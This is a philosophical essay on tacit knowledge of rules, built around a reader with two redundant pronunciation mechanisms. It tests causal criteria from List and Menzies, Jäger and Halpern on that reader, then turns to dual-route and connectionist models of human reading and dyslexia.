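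H also removes the paradox of the reader who seems to lose knowledge by acquiring a spare mechanism. List and Menzies prove that a higher-level state and its realizer can both make a difference, provided that the effect would be absent if another realizer replaced the actual one or if the higher-level state were absent. This condition holds for a reader who has only M1 and might not easily have had another mechanism instead, because losing M1 would mean losing H. Both M1 and H therefore make a difference. When the reader acquires M2, M1 stops making a difference but H still makes one.

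How the higher-level state is described matters, because some descriptions also fit List. If H were the state of having whatever it takes to pronounce all 25 strings, a complete look-up table would realize it. Condition (ii) normally excludes this state as a cause of List's response to *bad*, since an incomplete table would usually still have the entry for *bad*. But suppose the table is so brittle that damage to any entry destroys them all. Then, in every relevantly similar situation, List would have either all of the entries or none. The complete table would make a difference to all 25 sounds, so they would have a common cause in List.

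Jäger's first objection to List and Menzies applies to this case. Suppose scientists have only a crimson disk and a blue disk, and they show Sophie the crimson one. If the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue, and she wouldn't have pecked. On List and Menzies's account, the disk's being crimson therefore makes a difference to whether she pecks, although the exact shade is as irrelevant as before.

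Jäger's remedy is to consider everything that a candidate cause guarantees. The effect requires the candidate only if, in each case where one of these things held without the candidate, the effect would have been absent. Being crimson guarantees being red, and Sophie would have pecked at a disk that was red but not crimson, so her pecking didn't require crimson. Similarly, a complete table guarantees the entry for *bad*. If List had that entry without the complete table, it would still pronounce *bad*, so its response doesn't require the complete table, however brittle the table is.

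Another description that fits List is "having an entry for the string on the page". This meets both of List and Menzies's conditions on every string, but a different entry realizes it for each string, and no entry could handle another's string. M1 and M2 could each handle every string, which is why the definition of H mentions general mechanisms. Without that restriction, we could count any set of separate causes as one state by describing it as "whatever is responsible this time".

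The restriction also helps when one mechanism backs up another. On the five strings where M1 fails, having M1 in place isn't enough for the reader to say /b/. H fails condition (i) on those strings if M2 is missing in some of the relevantly similar situations, and passes if M2 is present in all of them. Jäger's second objection is that List and Menzies's results depend on how many situations count as most similar to the actual one, and that they give no good way to decide how many do.

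In the reader's case, it is more useful to ask why M1 fails. If M1 has occasional lapses that could affect any string, it is a general mechanism that is temporarily out of order. We can then define H as the state of having at least one general mechanism in working order, and H makes a difference to all 25 sounds. But if M1 always fails on the same five strings, it isn't a general mechanism for this rule, so it doesn't realize H, and M2 can't make up for that by handling those five strings.

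Yablo compares the relation between a mental state and a brain state to that between red and crimson. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that specific versions of the same general property must exclude one another, as crimson and scarlet do, and that brain states don't meet this requirement. M1 and M2 don't meet it either, since both are in place at once. List and Menzies's account is therefore a better basis for H than Yablo's comparison with colours, because it requires only that the lower-level state guarantee the higher-level one.

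### Copies and unlike mechanisms

Even if H makes a difference to the sounds, it may not explain them. Suppose Fred's talking makes Ted laugh. It is true that Fred was talking or walking, but it would be odd to say that his talking or walking caused the laughter. Lewis, who used this example, concluded that a bad disjunction of events isn't an event. If M1 and M2 have only their outputs in common, "M1 or M2 is in place" may be just as poor an explanation.

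Jäger needs a similar restriction for his account, because of a problem that McGrath raised for Yablo in 1998. Suppose Sophie also pecks at anything with a worm attached. A red disk necessarily meets the description "red or has a worm attached". If it had met that description without being red, it would have had a worm attached, and she would still have pecked. Unless the account excludes this disjunction, it implies that her pecking doesn't require redness.

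Some disjunctions are acceptable, however. List and Menzies imagine a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more. If a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg, taking at least 150 mg made the difference. This condition covers doses of both 150 mg and 200 mg, but nobody would object that it lumps unlike causes together.

Jäger suggests that a disjunction is bad if we can divide it into alternatives that are all much more natural than the disjunction. A natural property, in this sense, groups things that are really alike. He thinks pain passes this test even if it is a disjunction of neural states, because it seems no less natural than the countless detailed states that might realize it.

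Two copies of one mechanism also pass. If M1 and M2 have the same design, we can replace "M1 or M2 is in place" with "a mechanism of this design is in place". This description is as natural as a description of either copy, and it explains the sound in the same way whichever copy produces it.

Suppose M1 goes straight from the shape of the letter to /b/, while M2 recalls the letter's name, "bee", and keeps its first sound. Both are general mechanisms for initial b, but they would fail in different circumstances. A reader who forgot the names of the letters would lose M2 and keep M1. M2's method would also give the wrong sound for w, whose English name begins with /d/. If we know only that a reader has one mechanism or the other, we can't predict either failure.

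Serving the same rule isn't enough to make several states one. M1 and M2 both serve the rule that initial b sounds like /b/, but so do all of List's entries for strings beginning with b. One might argue that the rule unifies M1 and M2 by analogy with an example Yablo takes from Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. The physiological states that would count as wanting to be on that roof may have nothing in common that an anatomist could describe. Their relation to something outside the cat groups them together.

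Even when M1 and M2 are unlike, H explains why the reader can pronounce a new string that begins with b, and why losing either mechanism alone makes no difference. No comparable state underlies List's entries. The objection that a disjunction of unlike mechanisms explains nothing is therefore too strong, though H explains less than it would if the mechanisms were copies.

The difference between copies and unlike mechanisms is clearest when the reader revises the rule. Suppose the reader learns that initial b now sounds like /d/. If M1 and M2 are copies and learn in the same way from the same examples, both are likely to change. If they are unlike, M1 needs a new link from the letter to the sound, while M2 needs a new name for the letter, which the reader would then also use when spelling aloud. The reader could easily make one change without the other, and would then say /d/ for the strings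 on which the revised mechanism wins the race and /b/ for the rest.

Two copies of a mechanism can also come to differ. If a backup learns only from the strings it handles, and the other mechanism handles them all, the backup might never learn about the change. So a shared design is a good reason to treat M1 and M2 as one state when explaining present outputs, but Davies's evidence from revision would support treating them as one only if changes to one copy normally reached the other.

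H may also not be the kind of state Davies had in mind. He asked for a component mechanism or processor, and H isn't a component of the reader. If the mechanisms are copies, accepting H departs only modestly from his wording, since components of the same design operate in all 25 transitions. If the mechanisms are unlike, we can say only that some general mechanism or other produces each sound. It is therefore hard to argue that a reader with a race between unlike mechanisms meets Davies's condition as he stated it, although either mechanism alone would have met it.

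## What to ask for instead of one actual cause

When two mechanisms in a reader race to pronounce initial b, neither causes all 25 sounds, although each could have produced them all. Either this reader does not tacitly know the rule, or Evans and Davies were wrong to require one actual cause. Anyone who draws the second conclusion needs a different requirement that still excludes List.

### The case for the strict answer

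Philosophers introduced tacit knowledge to explain the responses that people actually give. A mechanism that played no part in a response can't help to explain it, even if it would have produced the same response on its own. In the race, M1 explains 15 sounds and M2 explains 10. On the strict answer, that is the whole explanation, so each of the reader's two states explains part of the pattern and no single state explains all of it.

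Quine's distinction between fitting and guiding supports this. Suppose one of his Danish schoolboys moves to London, picks up English by ear, and never again uses the grammar he learned at school, though he could still recite it. The grammar fits what he says but no longer guides it. The same is true of a mechanism that is always idle.

The strict answer also keeps investigators from claiming more than they have found. If M1 and M2 work in different ways, a linguist who credits the reader with a single rule will expect the 25 sounds to change together, but they may not.

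The drawback is that a delay of a few milliseconds can mean that someone no longer knows a rule. Knowing a rule is supposed to be a lasting condition that explains what happens on many occasions, and a condition that comes and goes with the timing of a rival mechanism doesn't seem to be knowledge. A defender could reply that many facts about people depend on small differences, such as who won a sprint, but winning happens on one occasion and doesn't have to explain what happens on others.

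Evans's account contains both ideas, since the disposition concerns what a speaker would judge, and the underlying state must help cause what the speaker does judge. When each rule has only one mechanism, a state that meets one requirement also meets the other. But in the race, M1's state would produce the right sound for every string and actually produces it for only 15. The strict answer keeps only the requirement about actual causes.

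### Sufficiency

The obvious replacement gives priority to the first part, and asks for a state that would be enough for the right output on every input. Halpern defines a sufficient cause in his book *Actual Causality* (2016), and Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, restate the definition. A context is a choice of values for all the exogenous variables. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ if it meets four conditions:

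- **SC1.** X = x and φ are both true.
- **SC2.** At least one conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
- **SC3.** [X ← x] φ holds in every context.
- **SC4.** No smaller part of X = x meets SC1, SC2 and SC3.

When M1 and M2 both run on every string, M1 passes because it is part of the actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, and because with M1 in place the reader says /b/ whether or not M2 is there. M2 passes for the same reasons, so the reader has two states that are each sufficient for all 25 sounds.

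In the backup arrangement, M1 is an actual cause on a string where it works, but it fails SC3 if there is a context in which M1 breaks down and M2 is missing. M2 passes SC3 because it would run wherever M1 failed, but it fails SC2 on this string because it never ran. The sufficient cause is M1 and M2 together, since M1 produced the effect and M2 ensures that it would have occurred even if M1 had failed. On strings where M1 does fail, M2 is a sufficient cause by itself.

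The race shows that Halpern's full definition does not solve the problem. The trouble comes from SC2, which makes actual causation a condition of sufficiency. Each mechanism meets SC3 on every string, but the mechanism that loses the race fails SC2 because it isn't part of an actual cause. As before, M1 is a sufficient cause of 15 sounds and M2 of 10.

But we can't simply delete SC2. If the reader would say /b/ whatever happened, then any fact about the reader would meet SC3, including eye colour. We also can't weaken SC3 by looking only at the context that actually obtained. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) defines such a notion, on which X = x is actually weakly sufficient for an outcome if the outcome holds in the actual context when we set X to x. But setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so everything true on the occasion counts as sufficient,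 in this sense, for everything that happened.

The range of contexts has to include more than the actual one, but not every possible one. If it includes contexts in which the reader is asleep, no mechanism is sufficient for anything. If M1 is in place in every context, being awake is sufficient. For tacit knowledge, the sensible range keeps the reader awake and the candidate mechanism working, and varies which mechanisms the reader has.

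That suggests a solo test. Suppose the reader has a certain state and no other mechanism for the rule. The state passes if three things hold for every input:

- with the state, the reader gives the right output;
- without it, the reader does not;
- no part of the state would be enough.

For M1, the first two conditions are [P1 ← 1, P2 ← 0] O = 1 and [P1 ← 0, P2 ← 0] O = 0, on all 25 strings. The second condition serves the same purpose as SC2 but does not depend on what caused the sound on a particular occasion. The third condition, which comes from SC4, excludes List's table because the entry for *bad* is enough for *bad* without the other entries.

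Both mechanisms pass the solo test when they overdetermine the sound and in the race case. In the backup case, M2 passes, and M1 also passes if its failures are lapses that could affect any string, but not if it can never handle certain strings. When two mechanisms split the rule's cases between them, neither passes, which seems right because neither could apply the rule to all of its cases.

The test also handles a small model that Chockler and Halpern use to show that SC3 doesn't guarantee SC2. In the reader's case, M1 runs only when M2 does, and either mechanism's answer would be enough to produce the sound. M1's running meets SC3, but removing M2 stops both mechanisms, so M2 is the cause and M1 isn't part of it. M1's standing state fails the solo test because M1 never starts without M2.

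No state passes the test unaided. To read *bad* aloud, the reader also needs mechanisms for the other two letters. Evans's definitions for names and predicates also depend on each other, and Wright objected that nobody could use either without already understanding the other. This objection doesn't apply to the rule for initial b, because we can identify its output, the first sound, without mentioning the other rules. In Evans's language the output is a judgement about a whole sentence, so we can test knowledge of a name on its own only by assuming knowledge of the predicates.

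The more serious difficulty is that an idle mechanism can pass the solo test. Suppose a reader has a complete look-up table and also M2, a general mechanism that starts only if the table has no answer. The table always has one, so every sound the reader has ever made came from the table. M2 still passes the test, so on this criterion the reader tacitly knows the rule. A defender of the strict answer will say that this case is the same as that of the Danish boy and his unused grammar.

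I would not expect ordinary usage to settle that case.

### Revision

Davies's nutrient case raises a different problem, because shared supplies make a stored list look like systematic knowledge. The solo test excludes the nutrients, since they can't produce a right answer unless the cells already hold it. Davies himself responded by requiring systematic revision as well as systematic loss.

If a reader has two mechanisms, the result of the revision test depends on how the revision is made. Suppose a teacher announces that initial b now sounds like /d/ and corrects the reader on five of the 25 strings. Without further help, Syst should then get the other 20 right, while List should get none of them right.

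Suppose that in the race a correction changes only the winning mechanism, and that one correction is enough. If M1 wins on all five strings used in the lessons, only M1 changes. Of the 20 untaught strings, the reader then says /d/ for the 10 on which M1 wins and /b/ for the 10 on which M2 wins, which looks like half a piece of knowledge. But if the lessons include at least one string on which M1 wins and one on which M2 wins, both mechanisms change and the reader gets all 20 right, just like Syst.

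If the teacher picks the five strings at random, the chance that they all come from one mechanism's share is about 6%, so most lessons would not reveal that there were two mechanisms. If a backup handles five of the 25 strings, the chance that the lesson includes none of them is about 29%, and the old /b/ would then come back whenever M1 failed.

What such a reader knows depends on what the revision test requires. On a strong version, a single change must be enough to alter every output that falls under the rule. Two mechanisms that learn separately fail this version even if they agree and overdetermine every sound. It is hard to accept that the reader lacks tacit knowledge because of something that might go wrong in a future lesson. Similarly, when people who have moved house drive to their old address because they are tired, we don't conclude that they never knew where they used to live.

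A weaker version applies the test to each mechanism separately. A change to M1 must alter everything that M1 would deliver, and likewise for M2. Both mechanisms pass in all three arrangements. List's entries still fail, because changing one leaves the other 24 unchanged. If M1 changes and M2 doesn't, the reader has two standing states that carry incompatible rules, one new and one old. That describes the reader's mixed performance better than saying the reader knows neither rule.

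The weaker version is preferable, but revision can't be the whole criterion, because the nutrient case has a counterpart for revision. Suppose List has a copying device that detects corrections. When a teacher corrects the first sound of *bad*, the device makes the same change in the other 24 entries that begin with b. List now revises its pronunciation as systematically as Syst does. Yet when List reads *beg*, it consults only one entry, and the copying device is inactive.

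The device carries information about which entries begin with b, and one might count this as some knowledge, but it carries no information about how to pronounce b. It would copy a wrong sound as accurately as a right one. The solo test catches this case, because the device produces nothing without the entries, and with them a single entry is enough for each string. Revision shows that a state's content makes a difference to the outputs, while the solo test shows that the same state could serve all of them.

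### Information

Both tests use causes to determine what information a state holds, but another approach starts from the information itself. In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed that a rule is psychologically real for someone if the mechanism behind that person's responses draws on the information that the rule states. He placed this kind of explanation between two familiar ones. A description of which outputs go with which inputs is not detailed enough, since it is the same for Syst and List, and a full description of the procedure is more detailed than necessary, since different procedures can draw on the same information.

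Peacocke's requirement allows two mechanisms to share a rule without sharing a state. Using E(s, o) again for "s figures in the causal explanation of o", and I(s) for "s carries the information that the rule states", the demand becomes:

∀o ∃s (E(s, o) ∧ I(s))

This is the some-state-each reading of the common-cause demand, plus a condition on the states. The condition excludes List because the entry for *bad* carries information about *bad* but not about *beg*. The condition has to apply to each state separately, because the 25 entries together imply that initial b always sounds like /b/.

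Wright's alternative to Evans's account supports a similar conclusion. He compares the study of meaning to the study of homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon gets home from an unfamiliar place, we would first write a programme that takes a description of what the bird can sense there and gives an instruction about what to fly towards. We would then show how a physically possible device could run the programme, and finally how pigeons embody such a device. We would not suppose at any stage that a pigeon believes the programme. Wright proposes that a theory of meaning relates to speakers as this programme relates to pigeons.

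The proposal allows for redundancy because the states that embody the programme's items of information need not correspond to separate dispositions or match the axioms one to one. A pigeon with two copies of part of the programme would still be a device that runs it. Similarly, M1 and M2 could both embody the rule for initial b, whichever of them produced a given sound.

But the proposal lets us say that a system embodies certain information without giving us a test for whether it does. Wright does exclude programmes with infinitely many separate items, since we don't understand how anyone could build a device that contained them. But List's table has only 125 entries, so a physical device could easily embody it. To say that Syst embodies the rules and List embodies the table, we have to look at how they produce their outputs. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Wright's alternative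 presupposes Evans and Davies's account and does not undercut it, and comparing Syst and List gives good reason to agree. Wright himself says that the idea of a system's embodying information urgently needs clarification.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Wright's further complaint that a match between a speaker's states and the structure of a theory might show only that the states are sensitive to the form of expressions, not that they have anything to do with meaning. Miller replies that a theory whose results have to give the meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. The complaint matters less for reading aloud, where the rule itself connects a written form with a sound. But for Evans's names, a criterion based on information needs an account of what makes a state carry information about John and not merely about the letter a.

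The information condition is also harder to satisfy than it looks when two mechanisms differ in kind. Suppose M1 goes directly from the letter to /b/, while M2 uses the information that b is called "bee" and a general principle about the names of letters. The rule for initial b follows from these, but M2 doesn't contain it as a separate item. On a strict interpretation of Peacocke's requirement, only M1's sounds come from the rule, so in a race between the two mechanisms the rule would be psychologically real for 15 strings. On a looser interpretation, a state that implies the rule is enough, and the reader meets the requirement.

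I think the looser interpretation is too loose, because a state could imply the rule in ways that have nothing to do with reading. For example, an encyclopedia on the reader's shelf implies the rule. If we also require the state to pass the solo test, we exclude the encyclopedia but keep M2.

The table below compares the strict answer with the solo test and the information condition. M1 and M2 are copies throughout, and parts of causes count as causes. In the backup row, M1 has occasional lapses that could affect any string.

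| Arrangement | One actual cause for all 25 | One state passes the solo test | Every output has a cause that carries the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup, M1 lapses on 5 strings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complete table, with M2 always idle | No | Yes | No |
| Division of labour | No | No | No |
| List | No | No | No |

The solo test and the information condition disagree only about the reader whose table produces every output. The original demand combines two claims, that the reader has tacit knowledge of the rule and that this knowledge explains what the reader says. The solo test is a reasonable criterion for the first claim, but the second requires each output to have a cause that carries the rule. A reader whose general mechanism never runs has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Likewise, the Danish boy in London knows his school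 grammar, but it doesn't explain how he talks.

Separating the claims also answers the strongest point in favour of the strict answer, which is that tacit knowledge must explain actual behaviour. One can accept this without accepting that a single mechanism does all the explaining.

### Degree of responsibility

All these tests have yes-or-no answers. Causation might instead come in degrees, so that M1 would count as more of a cause when it works alone than when M2 works beside it. Chockler and Halpern give the best-known measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. They define A's degree of responsibility for B as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make B depend on A. If A is not a cause of B, its degree of responsibility is 0.

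Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is critical, because switching any one of their votes would have changed the result. No other changes are needed, so k is 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, we have to switch five votes before the result depends on any remaining supporter, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. For a win by 1,001 to 0, the figure is 1/501.

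Suppose n mechanisms all run, and any one of them would be enough to produce the sound. The sound depends on M1 only after we remove the other n − 1, so k = n − 1 and M1's responsibility is 1/n. Each mechanism's responsibility is therefore 1/2 when there are two mechanisms and 1/10 when there are ten.

Halpern's 2015 definition of causation needs a slightly different measure of responsibility, because it holds variables fixed at their actual values, whereas the older definitions change them. *Actual Causality* defines this measure, and *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) uses it. The degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is now the smallest possible number of variables in the cause plus variables held fixed. For n redundant mechanisms, the cause is all n together and nothing is held fixed, so each mechanism again has responsibility 1/n.

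The two measures can differ for backups and races. When M1 works and M2 is idle, the sound depends on M1 once we freeze R2 at 0. Freezing R2 changes no values, so M1 has responsibility 1 on the older measure. On the newer measure, its responsibility is 1/2, because we count one variable in the cause and one held fixed. M2 has responsibility 0 on both. In a race, the winner gets the same figures as M1 and the loser the same as M2.

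Chockler and Halpern were uneasy about giving Suzy a responsibility of 1, because it depends on a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses, even though he is perfectly accurate. If we rule out that situation, Suzy's responsibility falls to 1/2. The equivalent situation for the reader is that M1 is missing and M2 is intact but fails to start.

### Why responsibility is the wrong measure of knowledge

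If a measure assigns responsibility 1/n to each of n redundant mechanisms, that value falls as added mechanisms make the reader more reliable. Suppose each mechanism has a one in ten chance of failing on any string, independently of the others. A reader with one mechanism fails to say /b/ one time in ten, and the mechanism has responsibility 1 when it succeeds. A reader with three mechanisms fails one time in a thousand, and each has responsibility 1/3 when all three work. If tacit knowledge required a responsibility of at least 1/2, the reader would lose it by acquiring the third mechanism. The same would happen at any other threshold above 0, given enough mechanisms.

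Chockler and Halpern suggest a use for this: low responsibility can indicate how well a system tolerates faults. If three states of a program each have responsibility 1/3 for meeting a requirement, the program can survive the failure of any two. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), which applies a measure of this kind to engineering failures, notes that the measure concerns only what is necessary for the outcome. Adding a spare mechanism makes the first one less necessary, but no less capable of producing the outcome.

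The measure also doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls a block of votes and may split it between the candidates. If this voter controls 1,000 votes and another voter controls one, the small voter still has responsibility 1/2, because a single change, the large voter splitting the block equally, would make the small voter critical.

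None of this makes it a bad measure of responsibility. In a 2010 experiment cited in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that the measure predicted how people divided responsibility within a group better than rival models did. But people who judge a team usually want to know how much each member mattered to the result. Our question about M1 is closer to whether a member had the skill to do the job, which is a separate matter.

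A better graded measure is the share of the rule's cases that a mechanism can handle alone. The next table compares this share with responsibility, using the newer measure and averaging over the 25 strings. (Chockler and Halpern average similarly when they define blame as expected responsibility. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which, each bears a tenth of the blame.) The first figure in each pair is for M1 and the second for M2. In the backup row, M1 can never handle five of the strings.

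| Arrangement | Average responsibility | Share of cases handled alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Backup, M1 fails on 5 strings | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, 1 |
| Race | 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 1 |
| Division of labour | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| General mechanism with a table of 20 entries | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0.8 |
| Both needed | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

M1's average responsibility is 0.6 both under division of labour and in the general mechanism with its table. Under division of labour, M1 can pronounce only 15 of the 25 strings. With the table, it can pronounce all 25, but 20 of them count for half because the table could have supplied the sound. M1's average responsibility is lowest in the race, at 0.3, although it could handle every string without help. On the share of cases, M1 gets a full score in both the race and the arrangement with the table, and 0.6 under division of labour.

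The last row shows that we have to identify the mechanisms before we measure their shares. Its figures of 0 are misleading, because M1 and M2 are two parts of one mechanism with a share of 1. The opposite mistake is to treat a look-up table as one mechanism, as our table does when M2 has 20 entries. A complete look-up table would then score 1. If we count its entries separately, each has a share of 1/25, and List gets the low score it should.

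Shares also depend on how we count the cases. M1 might fail on only five of the 25 strings, but if those five are common words, they could make up half of what the reader meets. Counting each string once is better for finding out which rule the reader has grasped. To estimate how often the reader will need M2, it is better to count every time a string comes up.

A share below 1 doesn't always mean partial knowledge, either. When two mechanisms divide the strings between them, M1 handles all and only the strings whose second letter is one of a certain three. It covers 60% of the rule for initial b, but all of a narrower rule about b before those three letters. Evans and Davies could credit the reader with tacit knowledge of that narrower rule, and of another for M2, without changing their demand.

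## Reading aloud as a human test case

Davies's example of letter-sound rules has a real counterpart in human reading. Most printed English words follow general correspondences between spelling and sound, so people can read an invented word such as *slint* aloud the first time they see it. Other words break the rules. *Pint* doesn't rhyme with *mint*, and nobody could work out how to say *yacht* from its letters. Many psychologists have concluded that skilled readers get from print to speech by two routes. On this dual-route theory, a lexical route looks up the whole word in memory, while a non-lexical route applies letter-sound rules.

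Coltheart (2006) explains in *Dual route and connectionist models of reading* that either route can pronounce a regular word such as *maid*. Only the lexical route pronounces an irregular word such as *said* correctly, because the rules would make it rhyme with *maid*. An invented word has no entry in the lexical store, so its pronunciation has to come from the rules.

Of the seven arrangements, this is closest to the general mechanism with a look-up table. The rules can handle any regular string, and the store has separate entries for the familiar ones. But the store also contains words that the rules get wrong, and these provide some of the best evidence about when the rules are operating.

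### How the two routes combine

*DRC* (Coltheart, Rastle and colleagues, 2001) turned the theory into a computer program, the dual-route cascaded model. It works in small time steps called cycles. On the lexical route, the visual features of the print activate letters. The letters activate words that contain them in the right positions and suppress words that don't. Each active word in a store of spellings activates its partner in a store of pronunciations, which activates the word's speech sounds. Each stage starts before the previous one finishes. Activation also flows backwards, so partly active sounds strengthen the words that contain them.

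The non-lexical route starts at cycle 10 and works from left to right, adding a letter about every 17 cycles. For *desk*, the rules supply a sound for *d* from cycle 10, *e* from cycle 28, *s* from cycle 45 and *k* from cycle 61.

Both routes feed the same units for speech sounds, with one set of units for each position in the word. When the sounds reach an activation of 0.43, the program pronounces the most active sound in each position. For *desk*, both routes support the same four sounds. For *pint*, they support different vowels, and the program takes longer to settle on the right one. If the lexical route is too strong relative to the other route, the program makes mistakes with invented words, and if it is too weak, the program pronounces irregular words as if they were regular.

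In some earlier versions of the theory, the two routes raced, and the first to finish determined the response. But if the rules finished first on *pint*, the reader would rhyme it with *mint*. In experiments people usually pronounce irregular words correctly but slowly, which suggests that the routes combine their outputs. In the 1970s the psychologist Jonathan Baron compared the two routes to two hoses filling one bucket. The bucket fills sooner with a second hose, even if that hose delivers less water than the first.

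Because the outputs are added together, the causal structure is slightly more complicated than in the earlier equations. Suppose that at some moment the entry for *desk* has contributed 0.25 to the activation of /d/ and the rules have contributed 0.2. (The program's actual arithmetic is more complicated, because activation flows in both directions.) Together they pass the threshold of 0.43, which neither would have passed alone at that moment. But either alone would have produced /d/ a little later. As with Bunzl's two rocks, both are needed only for the exact timing, so they overdetermine the sound that the rule requires.

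### Evidence from brain injury

If an injury damages the store of words but not the rules, the patient should read regular and invented words normally and give irregular words a regular pronunciation. This pattern is called surface dyslexia. Patterson and Behrmann's examples are *pint* read to rhyme with *mint* and *broad* read to rhyme with *road*.

Two patients showed the pattern especially clearly. KT, whom McCarthy and Warrington described in 1986, read 47% of common irregular words correctly and 26% of rare ones. MP, whom Behrmann and Bub described in 1992, scored 93% and 73%. Both read regular and invented words with almost normal accuracy.

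Patients with phonological dyslexia have the reverse problem. They can still read familiar words, including irregular ones, but have trouble with invented words. Elaine Funnell reported such a case in 1983, in which whole-word reading largely survived. According to the dual-route theory, such a patient can no longer use the rules and reads from stored entries, much as List does.

Similar differences appear in children learning to read. Coltheart describes some children who are behind for their age on irregular words but not on regular or invented ones, and others who are behind only on invented words. Evans expected that evidence about learning would distinguish a general state from a list, and it does here, because a child can fall behind in acquiring one while acquiring the other normally.

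The patients' losses match those of the general mechanism with a table, but accuracy alone can't rule out that the rules are a backup, used only when the table has no entry.

It is also uncertain how strongly the two dyslexias support separate routes. Evidence of this kind pairs a patient who fails at one task and succeeds at another with a patient who does the opposite. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that such a pair can make separate mechanisms the best explanation without proving that they exist.

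Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged copies of it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. By their strictest standard, 126 of the damaged networks kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one did the reverse. One mechanism can therefore produce both patterns, although the second was very rare, so finding both doesn't prove that there are two routes. Davies argues that the evidence favours two routes to the extent that two routes would make the pair of patterns more probable than one would.

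### Evidence from naming speed

Readers name common words faster than rare ones. They also name regular words faster than irregular ones, but apparently only when the words are rare (Pexman and Lupker 1995). The dual-route theory can explain this if the routes run in parallel, the lexical route is faster for common words, and conflict between the routes takes time to resolve. The entry for a common irregular word then delivers its sounds before the rules can interfere much, while the entry for a rare one is slow enough that the rules have time to support a wrong sound.

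The delay on rare irregular words is evidence against the backup arrangement. If the rules ran only when a word had no entry, they couldn't slow the reader down on a familiar irregular word. A reader can't know that a word is regular before processing it, so the rules presumably run on familiar regular words too. They should speed up the reading of those words, since *Early literacy experiences constrain L1 and L2 reading procedures* describes the model as responding faster when both routes activate the same sounds than when they compete.

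It is less clear how much the rules contribute to reading common words. The lack of a detectable delay could mean that they contribute little, or that their contribution arrives too late to matter. Two other findings suggest that the contribution depends on the letter's position. An irregular correspondence slows readers more when it is near the beginning of a word, so they are delayed more on *chef* than on *shoe*, and more on *shoe* than on *crow*. Extra letters also slow people down on invented words but have little or no effect on real words, so readers don't seem to wait until the rules have been applied to every letter of a familiar word.

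In the model, both findings have the same explanation. Suppose the entry for *desk* brings all four sounds to the threshold by cycle 60. By then, the rule for *d* has been contributing for about 50 cycles, but the rule for *k* hasn't started. So the entry and the rule for *d* both contribute to the first sound, but the entry preempts the rule for *k*.

The effect of position is not conclusive evidence for rules, however. Besner and his co-authors point out that Zorzi (2000) simulated it with a model that processes all the letters at once, and Kwantes and Mewhort (1999) with a model that works through the letters in order but has no rules.

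### One network for every word

Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, reject the division between rules and exceptions. In their account, one network learns to pronounce every kind of word. Connections of different strengths join its simple units, and training gradually adjusts these strengths until the network pronounces the words in its training set correctly. The network has no list of words and no separate mechanism for letter-sound rules. All the knowledge of spelling and sound in its connections affects how it pronounces each string.

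In 1989 Seidenberg and McClelland trained an earlier network of this kind on 2,897 one-syllable words, and it learned to pronounce 97.3% of them. But on two lists of invented words it scored only 59% and 51%, compared with 94% and 89% for skilled readers. Defenders of the two-route account could reply that the network had learned the words without learning the rules.

Plaut and colleagues gave the new network simpler inputs and outputs, with one input unit for each letter or group of letters that stands for a single sound and one output unit for each sound. The network learned all the words in its training set, including rare irregular ones, and read invented words about as well as people do. It still misread some unusual invented words, such as *jinje*, which it rhymed with "wine" because no word in its training set ended with the same group of letters.

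This approach explains naming speed by how consistently similar spellings are pronounced, rather than by whether a word obeys a rule. *Mint* has "friends" such as *lint*, *tint* and *print*, which support its pronunciation, and one "enemy", *pint*. In one standard experiment, the irregular words averaged 0.73 friends and 9.2 enemies, while the most consistent regular words averaged 10.7 friends and 0.04 enemies. Training on a common word strengthens its pronunciation enough to outweigh the effect of its enemies, so inconsistency affects naming speed most for rare words.

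Consistency also explains why readers in Glushko's 1979 study were slower on regular words with irregular neighbours than on those without. A simple division between regular and irregular words does not explain this difference, which some later experiments failed to find.

The network alone could not reproduce KT's dyslexia. Damage that was severe enough to lower its score on rare irregular words to KT's level also ruined its reading of invented words. Plaut and colleagues therefore trained a network with additional support from word meanings. Because of this help, the direct connections from spelling to sound never had to master every irregular word. When the researchers removed the support, the network's scores resembled those of the two patients, depending on how long it had trained:

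| Reader | Common irregular words | Rare irregular words |
|---|---|---|
| MP | 93% | 73% |
| Network after 400 rounds of training | Almost 100% | About 70% |
| KT | 47% | 26% |
| Network after 2,000 rounds of training | About 55% | About 30% |

In both cases the network still read regular and invented words almost perfectly.

The resulting theory, the triangle model, also has two routes, one directly from spelling to sound and the other through meaning. They overlap more than the routes in the dual-route model, because either can potentially read any familiar word, as *Using electrophysiological correlates of early semantic priming to test models of reading* notes. Davies points out that even losing the route through meaning completely therefore need not impair the reading of irregular words.

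### Where the dispute stands

Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) write in *The reading brain* that the dual-route and triangle models still dominate theories of reading. Both models include a pathway that uses parts of words and another that uses whole words. They differ on how the brain stores words and what causes surface dyslexia. In the dual-route model, surface dyslexia results from damage to the lexical route, while in the triangle model it results from damage to word meanings or their connections.

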